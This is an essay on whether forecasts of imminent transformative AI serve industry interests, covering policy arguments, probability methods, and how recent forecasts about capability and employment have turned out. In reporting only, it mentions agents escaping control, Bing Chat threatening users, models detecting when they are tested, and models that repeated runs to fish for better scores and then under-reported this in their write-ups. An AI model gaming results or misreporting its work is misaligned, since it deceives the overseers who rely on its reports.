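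Phillips is right that people outside the industry share some of its fears, but they do not all fear the same thing. Bailey warned about the systems that banks depend on, a much narrower concern than human extinction. The escaped agents are better evidence, since they show models acting against instructions and doing real damage. Seymour's central claim is compatible with both points, because a true warning can also attract investors. Neither writer settles whether it attracts more investors than regulators.

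Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, says that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it too early and made inexperienced users more willing to accept its mistakes. This harm differs from distraction because it affects the person reading the output, even if no legislature changes its agenda.

### Weak points in the reasoning, and the critics' replies

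A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Drug companies profit when people believe their vaccines work, and many vaccines do work. The critics' best reply is that officials often cannot check a forecast themselves and have to decide how far to trust the forecaster. In that situation, a financial interest is a good reason to ask for a second opinion. The same caution applies to scepticism, since a company that sells today's AI may gain if governments believe nothing more dangerous is coming.

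The premise has led some people to support policies that companies would oppose. Senator Bernie Sanders used it to propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that society must take on the industry's concentrated power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states its conclusion in its title. If the premise narrowed thought as much as some critics say, these arguments should be hard to find on the left, where suspicion of the industry is strongest.

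Critics can reply that even a ban leaves the industry's picture of the future in place. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that politicians who oppose the companies, Sanders among them, still repeat the idea that an AI revolution is near, and so are slow to notice the danger of a financial crash if investors have paid too much for AI. This is a fair example of how the premise could hide a policy option. Critics can add that proposed bills matter less than the policies governments adopt, and that a bill that cannot pass poses little threat to the companies.

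Some of AI's opponents think it is a mistake to dismiss the technology as hype. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that calling AI a con or a bubble is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening. They mention AI tools that have led the American government to revoke visas over people's speech. A government can misuse a system that works, and critics who rely entirely on the argument that it doesn't work will have few objections left if it does.

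The five arguments also predict different policies. The argument that safety rules keep out small rivals predicts that governments that believe the premise will pass strict rules, while the argument that development seems unavoidable predicts few rules or none. The argument about spending predicts subsidies, and the one about attention predicts weak enforcement of laws on discrimination and working conditions. Critics may answer that companies want different things from different parts of government, perhaps public money from an energy ministry and a licensing scheme from a parliament. That is plausible, since both would help a large firm, but critics then have to say which company wanted which policy, because a chipmaker, a start-up and a developer of free models will disagree about licences.

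Without such details, any result can be made to fit the theory. Subsidies enrich the companies, regulation protects them from competitors, inaction leaves them unregulated, and a debate about banning their products advertises how powerful those products are. A critic can avoid this by saying in advance which result would count against the theory. For example, if belief in the premise draws attention away from present harms, governments that accept it should afterwards do less about biased hiring software than similar governments that do not. If they do just as much, the argument about attention is wrong in that case, even if the companies have received cheap electricity.

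## The argument that governments must take the premise seriously to prepare

The argument for preparing early is that a legislature needs years to pass a law and set up an office to enforce it, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. If officials wait for proof that transformative AI has arrived, they will start writing rules when they should already be applying them. Defenders of this view conclude that a government has to act on the possibility before then, whatever it thinks of the companies that talk about it most.

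More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI's abilities change quickly but researchers need time to find out how they affect society. Officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. Waiting may not bring better evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply. They recommend no policies, and the dilemma they describe is as much a reason to avoid haste as to avoid delay.

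The European Union's AI Act shows how long the legal work can take. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the research institute BISI on the assessment by Bengio and colleagues. ChatGPT appeared before the law passed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a law they had planned around particular uses of AI.

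The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a think tank's guide for policymakers and their staff, examines whether capabilities could arrive sooner than that. It grants sceptics several points, including that some start-ups are overpriced and that companies can tune models to do well on tests, but concludes that AI could plausibly transform society within years rather than decades. One reason is that people can use AI to design better AI, whereas they could not use steam engines to design better steam engines. Another is that AI reaches users through networks and devices they already have. The guide says this conclusion should lead to "responsible action, not reckless acceleration", and it warns about concentrated power and unevenly shared benefits. It therefore accepts something close to the premise while sharing many of the critics' worries.

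### A century in a decade

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Loi and colleagues criticised, give the most detailed version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to take over much of the work of human researchers, including research on AI itself, and think this could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. To show how that would affect decisions, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. In that version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

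People and institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A rule like that does little harm in ordinary times, but at ten times the speed, a month's delay would do as much harm as a ten-month delay does now.

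MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the objection that governments need only make sure AI is obedient, since a sufficiently capable system could then solve these problems for us. They argue that some opportunities will have passed by then. Countries take years to negotiate treaties, and politicians serve fixed terms, so voters may choose the people in charge long before anyone knows what they will have to decide. Some bargains are also possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future wealth to a one-in-five chance of all of it, and could agree in advance to share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to agree.

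The last step in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is that much preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary. They compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started. This is fair for some of their proposals, such as training civil servants or agreeing in advance on a sign that the acceleration has begun. For that sign, they suggest the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers.

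Other proposals on the list would have larger effects, and they differ in whom they help. AI companies would welcome governments removing bureaucratic obstacles to using AI, or supporting faster research now so that later progress is less abrupt. They would be less happy with compulsory testing before release, or a union of computer scientists who refuse to work for firms that break agreed limits. A government could adopt only the proposals that companies like and still say it was preparing.

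### Demands for proof can also serve industry

Companies can also gain when officials doubt that powerful AI is near. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects recent calls to delay AI rules until the evidence is better. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave this reason when he vetoed a state AI safety bill in 2024, and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has made the same argument.

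Casper and colleagues print three statements that urge caution before regulating, black out the subject in two of them, and ask readers who made each one. The statements come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter about AI from members of Congress. The statements are hard to tell apart, but similar wording proves little about their merits. The case against tobacco in 1965 rested on large studies of smokers who had already fallen ill, while an AI catastrophe has not happened, so there are no victims to study.

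Their argument about who holds the evidence is better. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. The company fixed the fault but never published what had caused it. Technology companies also fund or conduct much AI research. Casper and colleagues found that a well-known call for "evidence-based AI policy" had seventeen authors, five of whom had business ties that the article did not disclose. If companies can keep information to themselves, a government that waits for evidence is partly waiting for them to decide to release it.

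Casper and colleagues argue that whether governments should wait for more evidence depends on the type of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does, while process rules govern how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they supply the missing information. The paper lists fifteen process rules, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the fifteen fully in place and the United States had one.

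They also answer two objections. The first is that the measures are too burdensome. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to carry out the most demanding ones. This reply works well for large companies, but not for a small developer that made no such promise and would have to pay for an assessor. The second objection is that paperwork will lead to stricter laws later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which would be a proper use of evidence.

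Kayser-Bril instead used the comparison with cigarette makers to criticise warnings of future harm. Both comparisons may be right, because one executive can warn of extinction while an investor in the same industry demands proof of the risk. A government can therefore end up with few rules whether it accepts or rejects the premise, and a critic who objects only to accepting it will overlook the harm that rejecting it can do.

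### Belief, probability and planning

A minister can take the premise seriously without agreeing with the companies that predict transformative AI within a few years. One minister may believe the prediction. Another may give it a 30 per cent chance, thinking the companies are probably wrong but the possibility is large enough to affect decisions. A third may decline to give a number and still ask what the country would do if it happened, just as a hospital rehearses for a fire without estimating when one will break out.

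Official debate often blurs these attitudes, and a single percentage can hide a great deal. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) explains why with the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

- The evidence that a star will come up amounts to 1/6, because you know of one star. Lohn calls this Belief, in a technical sense that is stricter than the everyday one.
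- A star could come up on as many as four faces, since only two are certainly blank. Its Plausibility is therefore 4/6.
- If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen carry a star.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures ignorance, which is lost in the answer of 1/3. Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, suggests recording certainty that something will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance as three numbers that add up to one. An expert who records [0.25, 0.75, 0] has strong evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, while one who records [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing. Both would report a 25 per cent probability, because a quarter of the evidence each has points towards catastrophe. The first might reasonably tell a government to do little, and the second should probably tell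 it to find out more. Lohn advises asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such percentages at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for anyone to calculate its odds, and that no theory exists from which to deduce them. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom because of such a number cannot justify doing so to people who reject the number. Their argument is persuasive about extinction but applies less to the arrival of transformative AI, where forecasters can extend trends in computing power and performance, although they still have to guess how those trends affect the economy.

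Planning for a scenario avoids the dispute about probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and argues that, for the most advanced AI, nobody can even list the events whose probabilities an analyst would want to know. It proposes that analysts begin by systematically constructing harmful scenarios. Loi and colleagues warned that a scenario can gradually become an expectation. A ministry that has spent two years on a plan for AGI may find it awkward to say that AGI is unlikely.

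The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests some protection against this. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the study. It advises officials to ask "What would we do if we are wrong?" and to write down what evidence would change their minds and whether it would arrive in time to matter. These habits are useful for sceptics too, since a plan that assumes slow progress can fail just as badly.

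### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how a forecast differs from a list of options. Suppose a government is choosing between doing nothing, subsidising AI companies in return for voluntary safety pledges, and requiring audits by law. The losses in the table are invented and represent harm to society in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Loss if transformative AI arrives | Loss if it does not | Expected loss at a 30% chance |
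|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Subsidies with voluntary pledges | 60 | 10 | 25 |
| Binding audits | 50 | 4 | 17.8 |

Each expected loss is 0.3 times the first figure plus 0.7 times the second. For audits this gives 15 + 2.8 = 17.8, so a government that compares all three policies chooses audits. If audits are not on the list, the government compares 25 with 30 and chooses subsidies. Its arithmetic is correct and its forecast may be reasonable, but it has picked the policy that suits the companies and is worse for everyone else.

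Audits do better than subsidies whether or not transformative AI arrives, so no forecast of its likelihood can explain why audits were left out of the options. Subsidies rank first only because of that omission.

The probability does affect whether the government should act at all. Audits are better than nothing once the chance exceeds 4/54, or about 7.4 per cent, and subsidies are better than nothing once it exceeds 20 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, a government that had audits as an option would require them, because their expected loss is 8.6, compared with 10 for no action. A government without that option would do nothing, because the expected loss from subsidies is 15. Leaving out audits therefore leads to subsidies where officials think transformative AI is fairly likely, and to inaction where they doubt it.

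A government that will not assign a probability can instead compare each policy's regret, meaning how much worse the policy turns out than the best one would have. The largest possible regret is 50 for no action, 10 for subsidies and 4 for audits, so a cautious planner would again choose audits if they were among the options.

Critics can fairly reply that the premise may itself be the reason nobody proposed audits. A minister who expects AGI in three years might feel there is no time to train auditors. This is the third step in the critics' argument, and only evidence about real governments can show whether it holds. The premise might also change the figures. Suppose a minister fears that audits would let a rival country develop transformative AI first, and so raises the loss under audits if it arrives from 50 to 80. The expected loss under audits becomes 26.8, and subsidies become the better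 option, as they do once the figure of 50 is raised above 74. But this fear is an opinion about audits and foreign rivals, and someone who agrees about when the technology will come can still dispute it.

The example also assumes that audits work fairly well and cost little, which may not be true of real audit rules. A much harsher policy could reverse the result. If it reduced the loss to 50 when transformative AI arrived but caused a loss of 25 when it did not, its expected loss would be 32.5, which is worse than doing nothing. Sceptics can therefore accept the 30 per cent chance and still reject a drastic policy.

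### Limited attention and the pressure of an emergency

Preparing for AGI takes skilled staff as well as money, so the insurance comparison understates the burden. Few civil servants understand both machine learning and the law. If a regulator has forty such people and moves ten of them to planning for AGI, it loses a quarter of its capacity to investigate biased hiring software, however small the new office's budget. Even people who think AI is overhyped and expect little from it worry about this. The Federation of American Scientists lists "policymaker distraction" among their main concerns, alongside fraud, poor procurement and systems that do not work.

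The report by Bengio and colleagues, which governments use, is a modest example of this narrowing. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The editors explain that they made the change after wide consultation and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, will consider the broader concerns. Nothing they say suggests that companies asked for the change, although several of the largest, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, were among the reviewers, along with about thirty civil society groups.

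Preparation need not take attention away from present harms. A duty to report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice as well as one that evades its developers' control. A new office could compete with existing work or support it, depending on what its staff do and whether the government hires more people or just gives current employees new titles.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that leaders who expect a decisive race to end within a few years could justify almost anything to win it, and recalled how the fear of countries falling to communism one after another drew the United States into Vietnam. Kannegieter was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who predicted AGI by 2027 and was raising money for an investment fund based on that idea. Some of Kannegieter's technical objections, such as the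 claim that language models cannot reason, no longer look convincing, but the political warning does not depend on them, because a deadline can frighten people even if it is wrong.

People who already have the expertise have an advantage in an emergency. A ministry that must judge a new model within a week has no time to train its own testers, so it will rely on the people who built the model or on a few specialists who used to work with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants who handle sensitive matters cannot easily use the strongest models available to the public, which leaves them poorly placed to question what a company tells them.

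Still, governments in a hurry do not simply do what companies want. Kannegieter's examples of emergency measures include nationalising laboratories and banning some large models, neither of which their owners would want. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that in the summer of 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to limit early access to its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyberattack abilities. These interventions held back products that the companies wanted to sell. But a request about one product does not establish what other companies have to do, and the public has little chance to examine it.

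People who object to the preparedness argument because they fear emergency politics should still want governments to build expertise early, while nobody is in a hurry. Their objection therefore supports much of the argument. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies hire technical staff and learn to check claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies' assurances.

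### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to prepare without accepting the premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its effects on society to spread over decades. The term does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They accept that AI's effects may be transformative, so they disagree with the premise mostly about timing.

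Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that forecasts often combine. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then adopt them and change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A hospital needs more than a month to reorganise its wards around a better model, because it has to buy the product, test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators. Institutions therefore have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they cannot be certain of this and describe it as the middle of the range they expect.

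They recommend that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but is more worried than they are about safety. He argues that AI systems develop abilities their makers did not foresee, which may justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. In their definition, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not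 yet happened, burdens those not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on advanced models would help for only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon match the best private ones, and that resilience lasts longer. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than a person can. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that computer security did not improve painlessly, since for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down some of the largest sites on the web.

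In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the slow spread of AI through the economy gives no protection against misuse, because a criminal can cause harm without first reorganising an institution such as a hospital. Their case on safety depends instead on whether defenders can keep up, which is much less certain than the pace at which workplaces will adopt AI.

A similar difficulty arises with research. If AI can speed up the development of better AI, it need only transform a handful of companies that are already eager to use it. The Centre for Future Generations points out that faster scientific progress would not require widespread adoption, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast makes the same assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of sudden takeoff and consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent. The faster measured progress turns out to be,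 the more their argument depends on rejecting such scenarios and the less on the history of electricity.

The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that whether the labour market will be recognisable in 2035 is the wrong question. It may well be, but AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This may be true, but it gives a government little to prepare for.

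### Measures that help either way

People who disagree about AI's future can support some of the same policies. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes between people who think AI is overhyped, people who think it is a normal technology and people who expect autonomous systems that may escape control. It finds that all three groups could support better testing, more openness from developers and more expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor add measures against particular kinds of attack.

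| Measure | Use if transformative AI arrives soon | Use if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI where people actually use it | Reveals dangerous abilities earlier | Reveals products that do not work |
| Reports of serious incidents | Shows early signs of systems evading control | Records ordinary errors, fraud and discrimination |
| Technical staff in government | Lets ministers check companies' forecasts | Helps agencies buy software sensibly |
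| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Makes AI-assisted biological attacks harder | Makes any biological attack harder |
| Better computer security in hospitals, schools and power grids | Protects them from AI-assisted hackers | Protects them from other hackers |

A government can adopt everything in this table without deciding whether the companies are right. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience as part of a national strategy to compete in AI. This suggests that the idea appeals well beyond the industry's critics.

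However, a list that every group can accept leaves out whatever any one of them strongly opposes, such as a halt to training larger models. If officials treated that list as the full range of sensible policies, they would narrow the debate even without hype. Resilience also works poorly against harms from which nobody can recover. The Federation of American Scientists supports resilience but warns that it should not excuse risks that developers could have prevented.

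Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, even though it requires only ordinary lawmaking. Many agencies would have to cooperate and Congress would have to find the money, while a president can restrict a few companies with a signature. They also see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. Resilience can therefore favour the industry, by the definition used here. If the public pays to protect its hospitals from attacks that new models make easier, and the developers pay nothing, the companies have fewer duties than they would under audits or liability for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour audits and transparency rules. But a government that rejected the premise and adopted only their resilience measures would treat the companies at least as gently as one that fully believed the companies' forecasts.

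## How forecasts that were called hype have turned out

As of December 2026, the target dates of some of the best-known AI forecasts have passed. Their accuracy matters a great deal to one form of the critics' claim but very little to another.

The first form of the criticism is that companies convinced governments that transformative AI is near when that claim was false or unsupported. Good evidence that it is near would refute this criticism. The second form is that the claim displaces other policies even if it is true, so the accuracy of forecasts can neither prove nor refute this second criticism.

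A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast went beyond the evidence available at the time. If a careful forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about three in ten of them should not happen.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as proof that experts reject short timelines. Salvaggio used it under the title *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. But the 76 per cent of respondents who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were judging whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in producing AGI, not when AGI would arrive. They could include researchers who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2028, and would exclude any who expected scaling to work, but not until 2070.

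AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Most therefore had less money at stake than an AI executive, but probably knew less about unreleased models. The society wanted the opinion of its whole community, but the members who replied may differ from those who did not.

The answer is also hard to score. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies were already using it in 2025, though less heavily, so the models of 2026 could count as either a scaled-up version of the old approach or something new. The survey is good evidence that researchers in 2025 disagreed with the companies about method, but it provides no evidence about when AGI or transformative AI will arrive.

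### Seven forecasts with dates

Other people did name dates. Three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, made some of the boldest forecasts. The best-known sceptics were the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. The table also includes *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues.

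| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI will be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Marcus, January 2025: no AGI this year, and AI replaces less than a tenth of the workforce | End of 2025 | Right |
| LeCun, January 2025: nobody sensible will make language models the centre of an AI system | About 2030 | Undecided, though leading systems still depend on them |
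| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Exaggerated for programming as a whole |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: AI takes over AI research | 2027 | Undecided, and ahead of schedule by one estimate |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2030 | Undecided, with early signs among young workers |
| Altman, June 2025: AI will work out new insights | 2026 | Right in mathematics |

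These seven forecasts are not a fair sample, since people remember bold forecasts better than dull ones. But they show that neither side has been reliably right.

Musk's deadline passed with AI still far short of what he had forecast. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026 the best model on one demanding set of software tasks succeeded about half the time at jobs that would take a human engineer five hours. That was impressive, but many engineers could do better. Amodei's forecast about code is harder to judge. He said in October 2025 that it had come true inside Anthropic, while other large software companies were reporting much lower shares of AI-written code. The forecast also concerned who types the code, and a programmer who no longer types may still spend the day deciding what to build and checking the result.

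### A proof that anyone can check

The mathematician Terence Tao predicted in 2023 that the AI of 2026, used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it since it was proposed in 1859.

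Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It ran to 17 million lines. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the people who maintain the language and its main library certified the proof as correct after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis.
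- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement, and not a similar-looking one.
- Several separate programs accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the announcement, but nobody had to take its word for it. That is unusual in this dispute, where officials mostly have to decide how far to trust a company. The critics were wrong on one point, because anyone who predicted in 2023 that AI would soon help solve famous open problems was right, whatever their motive.

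Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, though, because a machine can check whether a proof is valid. Few decisions in a hospital or a ministry can be checked that way. Even with the proof checked, the Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to explanations of its new ideas, so for the moment mathematicians could be certain that the theorem was true without understanding why.

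### Longer tasks, and a gap in judgement

Progress in programming is fairly easy to measure, because a program often either passes its tests or fails them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this to calculate a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

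A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a historical doubling time of about 210 days, which works out to a little over threefold growth a year.

People who follow these figures closely have misjudged them in both directions. In early 2025 ryan_greenblatt saw fairly compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that August, but they did not. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that they would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the guess much too conservative. The November figure was close to the original guess, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

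The speed of the trend is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more allowance for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. Equal multiples of the horizon also do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

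A larger doubt is whether the trend applies to work that cannot be marked automatically. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's November study included some less tidy tasks. Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

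*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular projections of the length of task AI can complete with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths projected from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from which tasks employees choose to give AI, but gaps that large are a good reason for a government not to take a task length of "27 hours" to mean that AI can replace an employee for three days.

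### AI that does AI research

The premise that these forecasts were hype depends heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development, as *AI 2027* supposed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find out. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, what used to be a year's progress would take between four and about nine months.

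METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's contribution was running five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect that during 2027 a company could prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo both worked on the original scenario, so they are assessing their own forecast, and the group published the update in a hurry and asked readers to look for errors. Still, the evidence surprised the whole group, and Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

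Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. An official therefore has to trust METR's judgement about data that only METR and the company have seen. This is better than trusting the company alone, but the evidence is far less open than the Riemann proof.

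A public experiment had less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

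Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better, but still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but note that models from a year earlier would have scored much worse.

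Both findings can be true, because AI can speed up research that it cannot do alone. If programming takes half the time on a project and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast, even if people still supply every idea. To more than double the project's speed, AI would have to help with the other half too. The Epoch experiment tested that other half, so the AI's failure in October 2026 is evidence against the claim that AI already does research without people, but much weaker evidence against a forecast for the end of 2027.

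### Fewer openings for young workers

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) mentions this forecast as a reason to examine the data, and uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide loss of jobs associated with AI. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

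The 19 per cent figure compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it does not necessarily mean that employers cut a fifth of the exposed jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations rose from 100 to 110, a 19 per cent gap would put the exposed group at 89. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, which is easier to overlook than redundancies.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. It remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept growing well after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller differences.

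The gap was 15 per cent in the data for July 2025 and 19 per cent by June 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach roughly 36 per cent by May 2030. That would be a serious loss of opportunity, but smaller than the half Amodei forecast and confined to the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs. A straight-line projection is unreliable if the technology is improving tenfold a year, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

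French data look similar. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily perform or assist. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

One prominent warning has already proved wrong. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that American graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment that summer, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is consistent with the payroll study, since a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and so not count as unemployed.

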